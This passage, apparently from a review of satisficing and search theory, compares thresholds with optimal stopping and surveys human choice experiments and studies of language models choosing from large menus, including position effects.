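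Simon discussed Stigler's model in his Nobel lecture and rejected this reading. He argued that the chooser must estimate both the cost and the return of another look in order to equate them, in a situation already too complex for it to work out the best choice. An aspiration level requires neither estimate. The reservation-value equation supports his argument, because it depends on the part of the distribution above r, which the chooser rarely sees. With r = 0.8 and uniform values, only one look in five finds a value above r, and the search ends at the first such value.

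Search theorists concede that buyers may not know enough to work out how much to search. Stigler wrote that a buyer in a wholly new market has no idea how much search would be rational, although he thought buyers usually know something about how much prices vary. Rothschild called it "absurd" to suppose that consumers know the price distributions they face, or behave as if they do.

An optimiser that does not know which distribution it faces can start with probabilities for the possible distributions and revise them as it searches. Rothschild shows that an optimal rule then exists, and that a computer could in principle find it because the search must end after a finite number of visits. Adam (1999), in *Learning while Searching for the Best Alternative*, finds that simple reservation prices remain optimal under a large class of learning rules. These results answer the charge that no optimum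 exists without full information, but they do not help a chooser that cannot compute one, since the calculation is now harder. Kohn and Shavell found that the threshold generally has no explicit solution, and derived upper and lower bounds instead.

Working out r also takes effort, so an optimiser should first decide how much effort to spend on it. That decision takes effort too, and so on without end. Eventually the chooser has to act on a calculation that it has not shown to be worth making, and the critic can call that satisficing.

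One reply to the regress is that the stakes soon become small. In the uniform example with a cost of 0.02, using a threshold of 0.75 instead of 0.8 lowers the net result only from 0.8 to 0.795, so a rough calculation is nearly as good as an exact one. This makes the regress less serious but doesn't end it, because a chooser has to know something about the problem to know that its error is small.

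A better reply is that the chooser need not calculate the threshold. Experience may have given it one that suits the usual costs, as Simon allowed, and training may do the same for a language model. But such a threshold suits only the conditions that produced it. If the experimenter announces a new charge, a chooser that calculates r from the charge should change its threshold on the first trial, while one that relies on past experience should change it only after further experience, if at all.

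The claim that every satisficer is an optimiser with hidden costs cannot be tested if the observer infers the costs from the choices. When values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, any threshold a is optimal for a cost per look of (1 − a)²/2. An experimenter can test the claim by setting a charge for each look and varying it. Suppose a chooser stops at 0.8 when each look is charged at 0.005, although the equation gives 0.9. A defender of the claim can say that each look also costs the chooser 0.015 in effort. In that case the threshold should fall to about 0.74 at a charge of 0.02, and to about 0.56 at a charge of 0.08. If it stays at 0.8 throughout, the hidden cost would have to be 0.015 at the lowest charge, zero at the middle one and −0.06 at the highest, which means the chooser would have to enjoy looking only at the highest charge.

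## What to record: provisional choices and search paths in experiments with people

The tests so far compare final choices under different menus, costs and values. Recording what the chooser does before its final choice allows more direct tests of whether it stops searching once an option meets a threshold. Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) collected such records from students at New York University for their article *Search and Satisficing*.

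### Paying people for provisional choices

Each option in the experiment was a sum of money, which the experimenters wrote out in words as a chain of additions and subtractions. For example, "four plus eight minus five minus one" would be worth $6. The students had to calculate each option's value, which the experimenters already knew. Simple options had three operations and complex ones seven, and menus held 10, 20 or 40 options. The values followed an exponential distribution with a mean of about $4 and a cap of $35. The students saw a graph of this distribution beforehand, so they did not have to learn it as they searched.

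In the standard version, 22 students took as long as they liked and only their final choices counted for payment. They often missed the best option:

| Options on the menu | Missed the best, simple options | Missed the best, complex options |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.8% | 23.6% |
| 20 | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| 40 | 28.8% | 65.4% |

A miss does not show whether the student stopped early or got the sums wrong. In the main experiment, 76 students chose among the same values under a different payment rule. They could select any option and change their selection at any time. The computer picked a random moment within two minutes, kept it secret until the end of the round, and counted whatever the student had selected at that moment as their choice. This gave students a reason to switch as soon as they found a better option, so their successive selections record their provisional choices.

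Caplin and colleagues ran two tests on this record. One checked whether each switch went to an option of higher value, as it should if a student works out one option at a time and keeps the best so far. They classed a student as a sequential searcher if the student's switches fitted this pattern better than those of 95 per cent of 1,000 simulated students who switched at random, and 68 of the 76 qualified. Larger menus led to more misses but hardly changed the fit, which was about 95 per cent for simple options and about 84 per cent for complex ones. But a maximiser reading down the page would also switch only upwards, so this test does not show that anyone stopped early.

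The other test was whether students stopped if and only if they held an option worth at least some fixed amount. For each type of menu, the experimenters estimated the threshold that best separated the selections students later improved on from those they stopped at. They let the threshold vary randomly at each decision, with a standard deviation of $1. They counted a student as having stopped only if a better option was still on the menu, because a student who held the best option might have looked at everything.

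| Options on the menu | Threshold, simple options | Decisions that fit | Threshold, complex options | Decisions that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | 90% | $6.36 | 81% |
| 20 | $11.18 | 87% | $9.95 | 78% |
| 40 | $15.54 | 82% | $10.84 | 78% |

Stopping at random would fit half the decisions. The "if and only if" is therefore a good approximation for most students, although a few followed no such rule.

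The recorded selections also indicate search order, since later ones tended to be further down the screen. For 53 per cent of the students, this top-to-bottom pattern was consistent enough to distinguish from random order. These students were less likely to find the best option when it was near the bottom.

### Two other explanations

Students whose first selection was valuable stopped quickly, and those who switched most often took much longer. This suggests that they didn't search for a fixed time and then take the best option they had found, because they would then have stopped at about the same time whatever they found.

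Alternatively, students might have looked at every option and made mistakes in the arithmetic. Caplin and colleagues modelled this by adding a random error to the value of each option and fitting the size of the errors to the final choices. For forty simple options, the fitted errors had a standard deviation of $3.54, almost as large as the average option's value. Even with errors this large, the model predicted that students would miss the best option 25 per cent of the time, but they missed it 38 per cent of the time under the random-moment rule. Errors of this size should also have caused far more switches to worse options than the students made.

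The number of misses is weaker evidence against this model than it looks. By the formula given earlier for how often a satisficer takes the best option, one with a strict threshold of $15.54 would miss the best of forty only about 11 per cent of the time, which is even further from 38 per cent. Some students must have had lower thresholds than the estimate, given up before reaching theirs, or made errors after all. The direction of the switches is better evidence for sequential search, and an experimenter who recorded only final choices would not have seen it.

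### Thresholds that rise with the menu

The estimated threshold for simple options rose from $9.54 to $15.54 as menus grew from 10 options to 40. This matters a great deal for the curve of quality against menu size. If we treat the values as exponential with a mean of $4 and ignore the cap, the earlier formulas give these average choices:

| Options on the menu | Satisficer with a fixed threshold of $9.54 | Satisficer with the estimated thresholds | Maximiser |
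|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $11.16 | $11.16 | $11.72 |
| 20 | $12.76 | $13.50 | $14.39 |
| 40 | $13.44 | $16.64 | $17.11 |

The satisficer's curve is already flattening at forty options with a fixed threshold, but not with the estimated thresholds. With those, the satisficer gains more from the last doubling than the maximiser does. This happens because the thresholds rose about as fast as good options became available. About one option in 11 was acceptable on the menus of ten and about one in 49 on the menus of forty, so a typical menu of any size held roughly one acceptable option. An experimenter who saw only the average choices would probably call this satisficer a maximiser.

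The rise also counts against the view that the students were optimising with search costs. In the reservation-value equation, the threshold doesn't depend on menu size, but in the standard task the estimated thresholds for simple options rose with menu size, from $10.05 to $11.73 to $16.38. For these to be optimal, working out one option would have to cost a student the equivalent of 32 cents on a menu of ten but only 7 cents on a menu of forty, although the sums were no easier on the larger menu. Caplin and colleagues suggest that students may have brought a habit from everyday life, where people often don't know what is on offer and searching more of a large menu helps them find out.

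The payment rule allowed another test of optimal search. In the standard task, the best threshold is constant, as in Weitzman's problem. Under the random-moment rule, the moment picked by the computer may already have passed, and then further search earns nothing. The chance of this grows over time, so an optimising student should become steadily less selective.

To test whether a student's threshold fell during a round, the experimenters compared the option the student held when they stopped searching in one round with an option they held when they carried on in another. If the threshold is fixed, the option they stopped with should be worth more, regardless of when they made each decision. If the threshold falls, this must hold only when they carried on at a later point in the round than when they stopped. The prediction failed in 24 per cent of all comparisons and in 32 per cent of those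 to which it applies under a falling threshold, so allowing the threshold to fall did not explain the students' choices any better.

As search theory predicts, the students' thresholds were lower for complex options, which take more effort to evaluate. Thresholds were also lower under the random-moment rule than in the standard task in four of the six conditions, though the difference was significant in only two. This looks more like the rule of thumb with rough adjustments that Simon proposed than like a calculation.

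The random-moment rule records people's provisional choices, but it also gives them a reason to search less. A further 29 students did the standard task with a two-minute limit, to separate the effect of the payment rule from that of the deadline. Averaged over all conditions, students missed the best option 33.7 per cent of the time in the standard task, 39.5 per cent with the time limit, and 43.6 per cent under the random-moment rule. The deadline therefore accounts for about six of the ten extra percentage points, and the payment rule probably for the other four.

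### Watching where people look

Provisional choices show only part of a search. If a student looks at an option and rejects it, or keeps searching without success, no new selection appears. Eye-tracking records some of these missing steps.

In *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (2011), Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues gave 41 hungry students three seconds to choose from 4, 9 or 16 snacks they had rated beforehand. An eye tracker recorded where the students were looking every 20 milliseconds. On average, they looked at 3.3 snacks when there were 4 and only 5.5 when there were 16. They usually chose the best snack they had seen.

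If people search fully, the chance of stopping should jump when the snacks or the time run out, and if they satisfice, it should jump when a snack reaches their threshold. In the data, it rose gradually with both the number of snacks seen and the value of the best one so far. Reutskaja and colleagues therefore preferred a hybrid rule in which time and value both make stopping more likely.

Satisficing can produce a gradual rise in data averaged over people, because each person may have a sharp threshold but the thresholds may differ. A more serious difficulty for satisficing is that, in the first two seconds, the chance of stopping never exceeded 50 per cent, even after a look at a top-rated snack. A satisficer with any attainable threshold should stop at such a snack. Each look lasted only about a third of a second, though, so people's eyes may have moved on before they had finished deciding.

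Thomas and colleagues, in *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice*, removed the time limit and offered 49 people menus of 9, 16, 25 and 36 snacks. A strict satisficer who has not seen the whole menu should choose the last snack they looked at. People did so in only 44 per cent of the trials in which they left some snacks unseen. They did not search everything either, and they looked at a smaller share of larger menus. They often looked back at snacks, apparently to compare them, and were more likely to choose a snack the longer they had looked at it. A probabilistic version of satisficing, similar to the hybrid rule, accounted well for their choices and response times. A model in which people compare options as they look back and forth better explained the link between looking and choosing.

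The evidence from product choice is more favourable to satisficing. In *A Satisficing Choice Model*, Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe (2012) recorded both search and choice among products that differed on several attributes. In their model, a product is acceptable only if it passes on each attribute separately, much like Simon's separate minimums. They found strong support for the satisficing stopping rule, and their model predicted held-out choices better than a standard multinomial logit did. However, the logit model lets good attributes make up for bad ones and has no stopping rule, so the comparison gives little evidence about whether a gradual stopping rule would have done better still.

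Outside the laboratory, the search path is easier to collect than the values. *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017) describes a study of book purchases that used the browsing records of 152,000 people. Some buyers did not buy from the last shop they visited, and the prices they saw did not affect whether they kept searching. Both results fit Stigler's rule of fixing the number of visits in advance better than they fit satisficing. But the researchers observed the price only at the shop that made the sale and estimated the other shops' prices from recent purchases. Errors in those estimates would hide any link between price and stopping. Dean also warns that the data have little statistical power.

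### When a larger menu makes choices worse

In some experiments with people, larger menus led to worse choices, which neither a plateau nor a rising threshold would explain. The best-known example is from a Californian grocery, where shoppers were more likely to stop at a table with 24 jams than at one with six, but bought more jam when there were only six, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

The evidence for this effect, called choice overload, is mixed. One review of the experiments found an average effect of zero, and another found that the effect depends on circumstances such as the difficulty of the choice. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2022) argue in *A Better Test of Choice Overload* that earlier tests were too weak to detect it reliably, and they report strong evidence of overload from a more powerful test.

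de Lara and Dean (2024), in *Rational Choice Overload*, explain how early stopping could produce it. They define overload as choosing a default, the option a person already has, more often from a larger menu. A searcher with a constant threshold cannot do this. If the default is above the threshold, the searcher takes it whatever the size of the menu. If it is below, the searcher keeps it only after looking at everything and finding nothing better, which becomes less likely as options are added. But if the threshold falls during the search, it can drop below the default before the searcher reaches a better option. This is more likely on a long menu, where the better option may come later. The threshold might fall because the searcher gets tired or, like Rothschild's buyer, learns from a run of poor options.

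Their experiment with 621 people recorded almost everything a researcher would want to know about a search. The options were again sums of money written as arithmetic, with a default at the top of the screen and 1, 10, 15 or 20 others hidden below it. The person pressed a button to uncover the hidden options one at a time, in an order the experimenters had set, and could stop at any point and take any uncovered option.

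Most of the overload came from people who began searching and stopped before they found anything better than the default. The later the first better option appeared, the more often people kept the default. This would not have happened if large menus had simply put people off searching. People were also more likely to stop the further they had searched, the better their best option so far was, and the more the options they had seen suggested that the menu was poor. Both tiredness and learning could explain this pattern. There was less overload when the experimenters told people that all values came from a single known distribution.

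Thresholds can therefore be higher for larger menus and still fall during a single search. These two changes have opposite effects on the curve of quality against menu size, so they could cancel out and produce a plateau even without a fixed threshold.

### What to log for a software agent

With a software agent, the experimenter can follow this last design closely. In the headphone example, the shop should show only a list of numbered listings and reveal each price and rating when the assistant opens that listing. The experimenter should log every listing the assistant opens, in order and including repeats, and can then work out the best value available to the assistant at each step. The assistant may not have evaluated every listing it opened.

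The log should also contain the assistant's provisional choice after each opening. Asking for it during the search could change the search, as the random-moment rule seems to have done with students. With a language model, the experimenter can avoid this by saving a copy of the assistant's context at each step, asking the copy which listing it would buy if it had to stop now, and letting the original continue without adding the question to its context.

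The assistant could also state its threshold in advance. Hey, Permana and Rochanahastin (2017), in *When and how to satisfice*, had 48 people enter aspiration levels directly. Participants could pay to learn whether any of a set of hidden payoffs reached the level they had entered, and could then enter another. The levels broadly fitted a theory that places each new one halfway between the bounds established so far, but participants' decisions about when to search this way fitted less well. A shopping assistant's stated threshold is only a claim about how it will search, so the experimenter should check it against the listings the assistant accepts and passes over.

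Finally, the log should record when the search ended, how many page views the assistant had used and had left, and whether it stopped because it decided to buy or because it ran into a limit. Caplin and colleagues excluded 94 rounds, nearly 9 per cent of the total, from their comparison of final choices because the student had not pressed submit before time ran out. Similarly, an assistant that reaches its page limit has not shown that it was satisfied.

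With these records, the experimenter can plot the chance of stopping against the best value found so far. Each assistant and menu size should have its own plot, because pooling data with different thresholds would make a sharp jump look gradual. If an assistant is a satisficer with a fixed threshold, its chance of stopping should jump at the same value throughout the search, and it should buy the last listing it opened unless it has opened them all. To tell a satisficer from a maximiser with search costs, the experimenter still has to vary the charge for opening a listing.

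## Giving language models larger menus

Most experiments with language models put the whole menu into a single prompt, so there is no search to log. Usually only one option is right, and the experimenter measures accuracy instead of the value of the chosen option. Models tend to become less accurate as such menus grow.

### Building the test

The experimenter starts with questions that each have one known best option, then adds wrong options, called distractors, without changing the questions. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) uses the same 200 requests to a virtual assistant with menus of 4, 10, 20, 50, 100 and 151 possible intents. Each menu includes every option from the smaller ones, so any change in accuracy comes from the added options. The model sees each menu in as many orders as the menu has options, with every option appearing exactly once in each position.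 The largest menu therefore takes 151 runs per question, but using a fresh random order for each run would allow fewer. Menu sizes should roughly double at each step, for the reason given earlier.

A larger menu also makes a longer prompt. The experimenter therefore needs a control prompt with the extra length but no extra options.

The added options also have to be wrong answers. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 93.7 per cent of 981 exam questions correctly with five options and 83.1 per cent with ten. However, the ten-option version also changed the order and labels of the options, and some of the added options may have been correct. Almost any unrelated option is a correct answer to a negative question such as "which of these is not a mammal?". With ten options, the model scored 62.6 per cent on questions that a rough rule classed as negative and 88.0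 per cent on the others. With five options, the two groups differed by about one point.

Accuracy falls partly because lucky guesses become rarer as options are added. *ArchitectureIQ* (2026) assumes that a model knows a share *a* of the answers and guesses the rest, which gives an accuracy of a + (1 − a)/n with n options. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, correct for guessing with the formula (accuracy − 1/n)/(1 − 1/n). If a model either knows each answer or guesses, this corrected figure equals *a* at every menu size. GPT-6 Astra's result with five options implies that *a* is 0.92, which would give an accuracy of 92.9 per cent with ten. Rarer lucky guesses therefore explain less than one point of its ten-point fall.

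### How far accuracy falls

Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Overwhelmed by Choice*, tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma, Llama and Phi families on menus of 5 to 160 options. The tasks included finding the relevant passage for a question, diagnosing patients and classifying scientific papers. Accuracy fell on every task as the menus grew. The table gives results for 1,000 passage-finding questions and for an extension of the diagnosis task to 640 options.

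| Model | Parameters | Task | 5 options | 160 options | 640 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | passages | 88.0% | 28.7% | not tested |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | passages | 95.3% | 62.2% | not tested |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | passages | 99.3% | 91.2% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | not published | diagnosis | 98.5% | 77.5% | 49.0% |

On the diagnosis task with 640 options, the three open models' accuracy was about 0, 2 and 9 per cent. Asking models to reason step by step or to criticise their first answer sometimes raised accuracy, but it still fell as menus grew.

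*Rigel-Ladon* (2026) finds that when a small model chooses from menus of 2 to 35 options, the log odds of a right answer fall linearly with the log of the number of distractors, with a slope between 0.68 and 0.88. Each doubling of the distractors therefore divides the odds by 1.6 to 1.8. GPT-5.4's odds fell from about 66 to 1 with five options to just under 1 to 1 with 640, an average slope of 0.83. Four menu sizes are too few to establish a law, but the odds show no sign of levelling off.

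The kind of distractor matters as well as the number. Lee and Son took 30 Korean sentences, each with a spelling or spacing error, and hid each one among correct sentences 1,000 times, drawing new distractors each time. With 100 options, Gemini 3 Pro Preview found the error 99 per cent of the time among simple sentences and 86 per cent when the distractors included complex ones. The open model EXAONE-4.0-32B fell from 71 to 14 per cent.

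### Longer prompts are not the main cause

Lin and colleagues added up to 7,520 tokens (words or parts of words) of irrelevant text while keeping the same options. On the passage task, no model lost more than half a point, and Phi-4-mini improved. On the diagnosis task, the largest loss was 8.5 points, for Llama. Phi-4-mini lost at most 5.5 points there, but it fell from 85 to 9 per cent when its menu grew from 5 options to 160.

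This control was fairly easy for the models. The added text was a short passage, explicitly described as irrelevant and repeated many times. The 160-option diagnosis prompt was also much longer, at about 18,600 tokens. Better evidence comes from the task of classifying scientific papers, where accuracy still fell even though the 160-option prompt had only about 1,400 tokens.

Lee and Son used more varied padding, including ordinary prose, symbols and numbered lists. With 100 options, the kind and placement of the padding changed Gemini 3 Pro Preview's accuracy by at most 6 points. HyperCLOVAX-Think's accuracy varied by 47 points among simple sentences, so experimenters should run this control on each model they test.

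### What a fall in accuracy can mean

An errorless maximiser would find the right answer on every menu, and so would an errorless satisficer if only the right answer met its threshold. Without errors, larger menus would lower accuracy only for a satisficer whose threshold was low enough to accept some distractors.

A maximiser that misjudges options will also miss the best one more often on larger menus. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested a model called Kev-4B that scores each option separately, so the length of the menu cannot affect its judgement of any one option. On questions where the right answer had a serious rival, its accuracy still fell from 75 per cent with two options to 58 per cent with 255.

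Rajput and colleagues tested whether the menu affects the judgements themselves by measuring the ratio of the right answer's probability to that of its strongest rival as they added other options. The ratio should stay the same if the model judges each option independently. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every option instead of writing an answer. With 255 options, most of them irrelevant, the ratio typically shifted by a factor of nearly three, after allowing for random variation between runs.

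Lin and colleagues also found that the right answer's lead over the strongest distractor shrank on larger menus, and became negative for Llama and Phi-4-mini. The right answer's score fell sharply while the strongest distractor's score stayed fairly level. They conclude that the main cause is weakening confidence in the right answer, but their scores are logarithms of probabilities, and the options' probabilities cannot add up to more than one. Adding options lowers every option's share, while the strongest of many distractors is likely to be stronger than the strongest of a few. These two effects could keep the strongest distractor's score level even if the model's underlying rating of each option never changed.

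Their evidence on early favourites is harder to explain this way. They identified the strongest distractor in a list and inserted the right answer at different points. The later the right answer appeared, the more often the model kept its earlier favourite. On menus of 160 diagnoses, Llama chose from the first fifth of the list 81 per cent of the time, although the right answers were spread evenly. The preference for early options remained when the numbering ran backwards, so the models were not just favouring low numbers.

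Early stopping would also produce this pattern, but it is a poor explanation for the stronger models' results. Gemini 3 Pro Preview made mistakes on 14 per cent of Lee and Son's harder 100-option menus, but chose from the first twenty options only 14 per cent of the time. A model that stopped early should have chosen from those twenty more than 20 per cent of the time.

### Regrouping and shuffling

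Regrouping can help distinguish a satisficer from a model that cannot compare so many options at once. Suppose the chooser picks one option from each group of ten and then chooses among the winners, in their original order. For a satisficer with a fixed threshold, the first acceptable option on the whole menu wins its group and is also the first acceptable winner, so the final choice stays the same. The choices of an errorless maximiser and of Kev-4B also stay the same, because the option with the highest score wins every round. Regrouping improves a model's choices only if its judgement depends on which options it sees together, or if its errors vary from call to call and another call corrects some of them.

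Lin and colleagues tried regrouping. They also had models choose from the options in several shuffled orders, then choose among their own picks. They report gains of roughly 20 points at 160 options on both the passage and diagnosis tasks. In their detailed comparison on the passage task, Llama scored 57.5 per cent in a single pass, 71.0 per cent with regrouping and 76.5 per cent with shuffling.

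The figure for shuffling needs checking, because the same paper also gives an average of only 54.4 per cent over five repetitions with different random orders, apparently for the same model, task and menu size, and does not explain the difference. The methods also used more computation, about 6 calls per question for shuffling and 42 for regrouping. Running the original order the same number of times would show how much of the gain comes from the extra attempts alone.

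If the gain from regrouping remains under that control, it suggests that the model's ability to compare options is limited, so that it can recognise the right answer in a small group but not in a long list. Regrouping would also help a chooser that reads only a fixed number of options at a time, because it would then read every option, but it would not help a satisficer with a fixed threshold.

When a menu is split into groups, the model must see the actual options in each group, not just category names. In *AdaMenu* (Yan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), models were 17 to 31 points less accurate when they chose a category and then an option within it than when they chose from the full menu. Many errors came from choosing the wrong category. For example, most models chose "utility" for a question about an electricity bill, but the right option was under "banking". Rafe and Das (2026) also found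 that choosing a category first made most models less accurate, in *Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*.

A few wrong options that are easily confused with the right one seem to affect Jev's accuracy more than the length of the menu does, so a shorter menu may not help if it keeps them. Rafe and Das enlarged the menus for 600 requests from 5 options to 150, and Jev's accuracy fell from 99.0 to 91.3 per cent. Yan and colleagues used a newer version of Jev and a similar set of requests, and cut the 150 options to about ten that looked relevant to each request. Accuracy rose only from 92.3 to 93.0 per cent.

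### Unstable choices on large menus

A model that is limited in how much it can compare might also choose differently each time it sees the same large menu. In *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed models each question with its options in eight different orders. Their legal questions included 125 with four options and 125 with 32. Two versions of Jev changed their choice at least once on about 21 per cent of the four-option questions and about 70 per cent of the 32-option questions. GLM-5.3-Flash changed its choice on 98 per cent of the 32-option questions. GPT-6.1-sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash were also less stable and less accurate with 32 options.

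Song and colleagues warn that the groups contain different questions, so the questions with 32 options may be harder. Across their wider collection, Jev's instability did not rise steadily between four and ten options.

Some models also change their answers when the order stays the same. GLM-5.3-Flash gave more than one answer to 58 per cent of the 1,700 questions in the main collection when each was asked eight times in identical requests. Changing the order raised the share of questions with changed choices by only 2 to 7 percentage points for the six language models, compared with 26 for Jev. Changed choices on a large menu are therefore weak evidence about how a model compares options unless the experimenter also repeats the same order.

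### Accuracy is not value

In these experiments, the best option stays the same and the added distractors only make it harder to find. When a shop adds listings of the same average quality, the best one tends to improve, as the earlier formulas for menu size predict. A model's accuracy can therefore fall without its choices getting worse.

For example, suppose values follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. A chooser that always finds the best of 10 options gets 2.93 on average. If it always takes the second best of 160, it gets 4.66. Its accuracy has fallen from 100 per cent to zero, but its choices are worth more. A test of maximising therefore needs menus with graded values, so that the experimenter can see whether the model's mistakes lose more value than the extra options add. This happened in a market simulation, where longer result lists lowered welfare.

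## Changing the order of options to detect early stopping

An experimenter can also change only the order of the options. An errorless maximiser with a clear favourite chooses it wherever it appears, while a satisficer that searches from the top tends to choose an early option. If an option's place in the list alone changes how often it is chosen, this is called a position effect. Studies of shopping and tool choice by language models have found large position effects, but early stopping is only one possible cause.

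### What early stopping predicts

Suppose the options appear in random order, each has probability p of reaching the threshold, and the satisficer searches from the top. It takes the option in position k if that option is acceptable and the k − 1 options before it are not. The probability of this is

P(position k) = p(1 − p)<sup>k−1</sup>

Each position's share is therefore 1 − p times the previous position's share. If none of the n options is acceptable and the satisficer goes back for the best one, that option is equally likely to be in any position, which adds (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>/n to every share.

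With ten options and p = 0.2, the satisficer takes the first option 21 per cent of the time, the fifth 9 per cent and the tenth 4 per cent, whereas a maximiser takes each option 10 per cent of the time. The satisficer makes 73 per cent of its choices from the first half of the list, so about 36 choices give an 80 per cent chance of detecting its bias towards early options. If p is only 0.02, it makes 50.5 per cent of its choices from the first half, and the bias is practically undetectable.

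An even spread of choices therefore does not rule out a satisficer with a high threshold, or one that searches in its own order. The experiments with sums of money showed that many people search from the top, but a shopping assistant might start with familiar brands. Shuffling the page would then spread its choices evenly over the positions even if it stopped at the first acceptable pair.

A lean towards the top is also weak evidence for stopping, because many choosers would show one. Four further predictions are more specific.

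The options after the accepted one should not affect a satisficer's choice. If the satisficer takes the fourth listing, it should take the same one again after the experimenter deletes or replaces every listing from the fifth onwards.

A satisficer should therefore ignore a better option placed after an acceptable one, however much better it is. The experimenter should vary how much better the later option is. If the chooser misses later options that are slightly better but picks those that are much better, it is examining the later options but judging them imprecisely.

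With a fixed threshold, the average value of the accepted options should be the same at every position, because each is a random draw from the options above the threshold. On short menus the average falls slightly towards the end, where more of the choices are made by going back to pick the best option after none has met the threshold. In the example with ten options and uniform values, it falls from 0.89 to 0.85. A threshold that falls during the search would make the average fall more steeply. If a chooser considers every option but favours early positions, the average would rise with position, because a late option has to be better to be chosen. The average is also the same at every position for an errorless maximiser, so this test helps only when choices favour early positions.

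A satisficer should favour options near the top of the list, so reversing the order should shift its choices towards the options that used to come last. The experimenter should change the labels separately from the order, since a model might favour the label "A" wherever it appears.

### Other causes of a position effect

A chooser may have a habit of picking a certain slot or label whatever it contains. It may pay less attention to some parts of the text, as the early favourites in very large menus suggested. Or it may be a maximiser that considers every option and uses position to break ties. Two of the tests above, together with a menu where only the last option is good enough, distinguish these three possibilities from early stopping.

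| Chooser | Acceptable option first, much better one later | Only the last option acceptable | Identical options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer searching from the top | takes the first | takes the last | takes the first |
| Maximiser that breaks ties by position | takes the better one | takes the last | takes its favoured slot |
| Chooser with a slot habit | takes its usual slot | takes its usual slot | takes its usual slot |
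| Maximiser that reads some positions poorly | usually takes the better one | usually takes the last | tends to take a slot it reads well |

An option's position can also be evidence of its quality. Shops often put their most relevant results first, so a maximiser that is unsure about quality may be right to favour the top. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), models picked four of 48 song titles to assess. Sorting the titles by other agents' recommendations, instead of shuffling them, made 12 of 13 models herd more. However, the experimenters also told the models that the list was in order of popularity, so the models may have been using the order as evidence. In a test for early stopping, the experimenter should tell the model that the order is random.

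Breaking ties by position is the mildest case of a more general rule, in which the chooser adds a bonus to the value of any option in a favoured position and then picks the highest total. A tiny bonus matters only between equally good options, but a large one can outweigh real differences in value. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found something like this when twelve models chose between investments with stated returns and risks. The models rejected any investment that was worse on both measures. Moving an investment could change the value they attached to it, but this affected their choices only when they were close to indifferent.

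### Showing every pair in both orders

The simplest order test presents two options twice, with the order swapped the second time. Żatuchin (2026) used it in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, where older models chose between a human-written and a model-written description of the same item. If a model picks the same text both times, content decided the choice, but if it picks the text in the same position both times, position did. Across 27 runs, position decided the choice for between 8 and 84 per cent of the items, with a median of 40 per cent.

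If each pair of options is shown in both orders, a satisficer that reads from the top will pick the first-listed option at least half the time. When both options are acceptable, it picks whichever is listed first. Otherwise it picks the same option in both orders, and that option is listed first in one of them. In one run, GPT-3.5 picked the second text about nine times in ten, so it was not following this rule.

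If the experimenter knows the options' values, swapping their order can also distinguish a satisficer that stops early from a maximiser that adds a bonus to the first option. Suppose values are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.5 takes whichever option comes first when both are above 0.5, which happens in a quarter of pairs. A maximiser that adds 0.134 to the first option's value also takes whichever comes first in a quarter of pairs, but these are the pairs whose values differ by less than 0.134. The satisficer can do this when the values differ by up to 0.5. It also chooses correctly between 0.49 and 0.51 in either order, while the maximiser takes whichever is first.

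### Menus shown all at once

A language model processes its whole prompt before it writes the first word. When the prompt contains every option, the model saves nothing by stopping early, so a preference for options near the top can only mean that later options have less influence on the answer. But a model that reasons in writing may discuss the options one by one and settle on one before it reaches the end, and its text then roughly shows its search path. Most of the evidence on position comes from prompts that list every option.

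In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, a request and two tools that might carry it out. The model had to call one of them, and every pair appeared in both orders. When the listings were identical, the models called the first-listed tool 86 per cent of the time, 72 percentage points more often than the second. For nano, the gap shrank to 47 points when the tools were equivalent but had different descriptions. It disappeared when one tool did not cover the region or language the task required.

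The gap's disappearance is equally consistent with tie-breaking and early stopping, because a satisficer would also reject a tool that cannot do the job. It does rule out a pure habit of choosing whatever is in a particular position.

Wang's results on sales language are more informative. When the first listing was plain and the second contained several phrases of praise, nano called the second 98 per cent of the time, although the first would also have done the job. In a separate exploratory experiment with five tools, DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini always picked the tool with the most promotional description, regardless of its position. A satisficer that accepted any capable tool would often have stopped before reaching it. However, a satisficer with a threshold so high that only praised tools passed could make the same choices, and the experimenter would need more than two levels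 of quality to rule that out.

Some of the position preferences were also the opposite of what a satisficer reading from the top would show. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two neutral listings only 21 per cent of the time. Nano itself favoured the second slot by 71 points when the praised tool's numeric limit was too low, such as an email sender limited to 3 recipients when the task had 120. Simple tie-breaking does not explain nano's reversal either, since one of the tools was plainly better. Wang made most of these comparisons after seeing the data, so they need repeating.

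#### How much position is worth in money

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked GPT-4o to recommend one of two headphone models or one of two coffee machines, with marketing sentences added to some descriptions. GPT-4o picked the first product in 56.3 per cent of 14,976 trials, and in about 65 per cent when the marketing had little effect. The overall rate can therefore understate the bias towards the first product when nothing else distinguishes the two.

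They also measured how much the first slot was worth in money. When identical products had the same price, every model nearly always took the first. They then raised the price of one product until the model chose it only half the time. For the models that were sensitive to price, the first slot was worth at most 3.2 per cent of the price. A satisficer would keep taking an acceptable first product even when a cheaper one came next. It could match these results only if its price limit were just above the price of each product, even though the headphones alone ranged from about $60 to $200. Tie-breaking, or a very small bonus for the first slot, explains the results much better.

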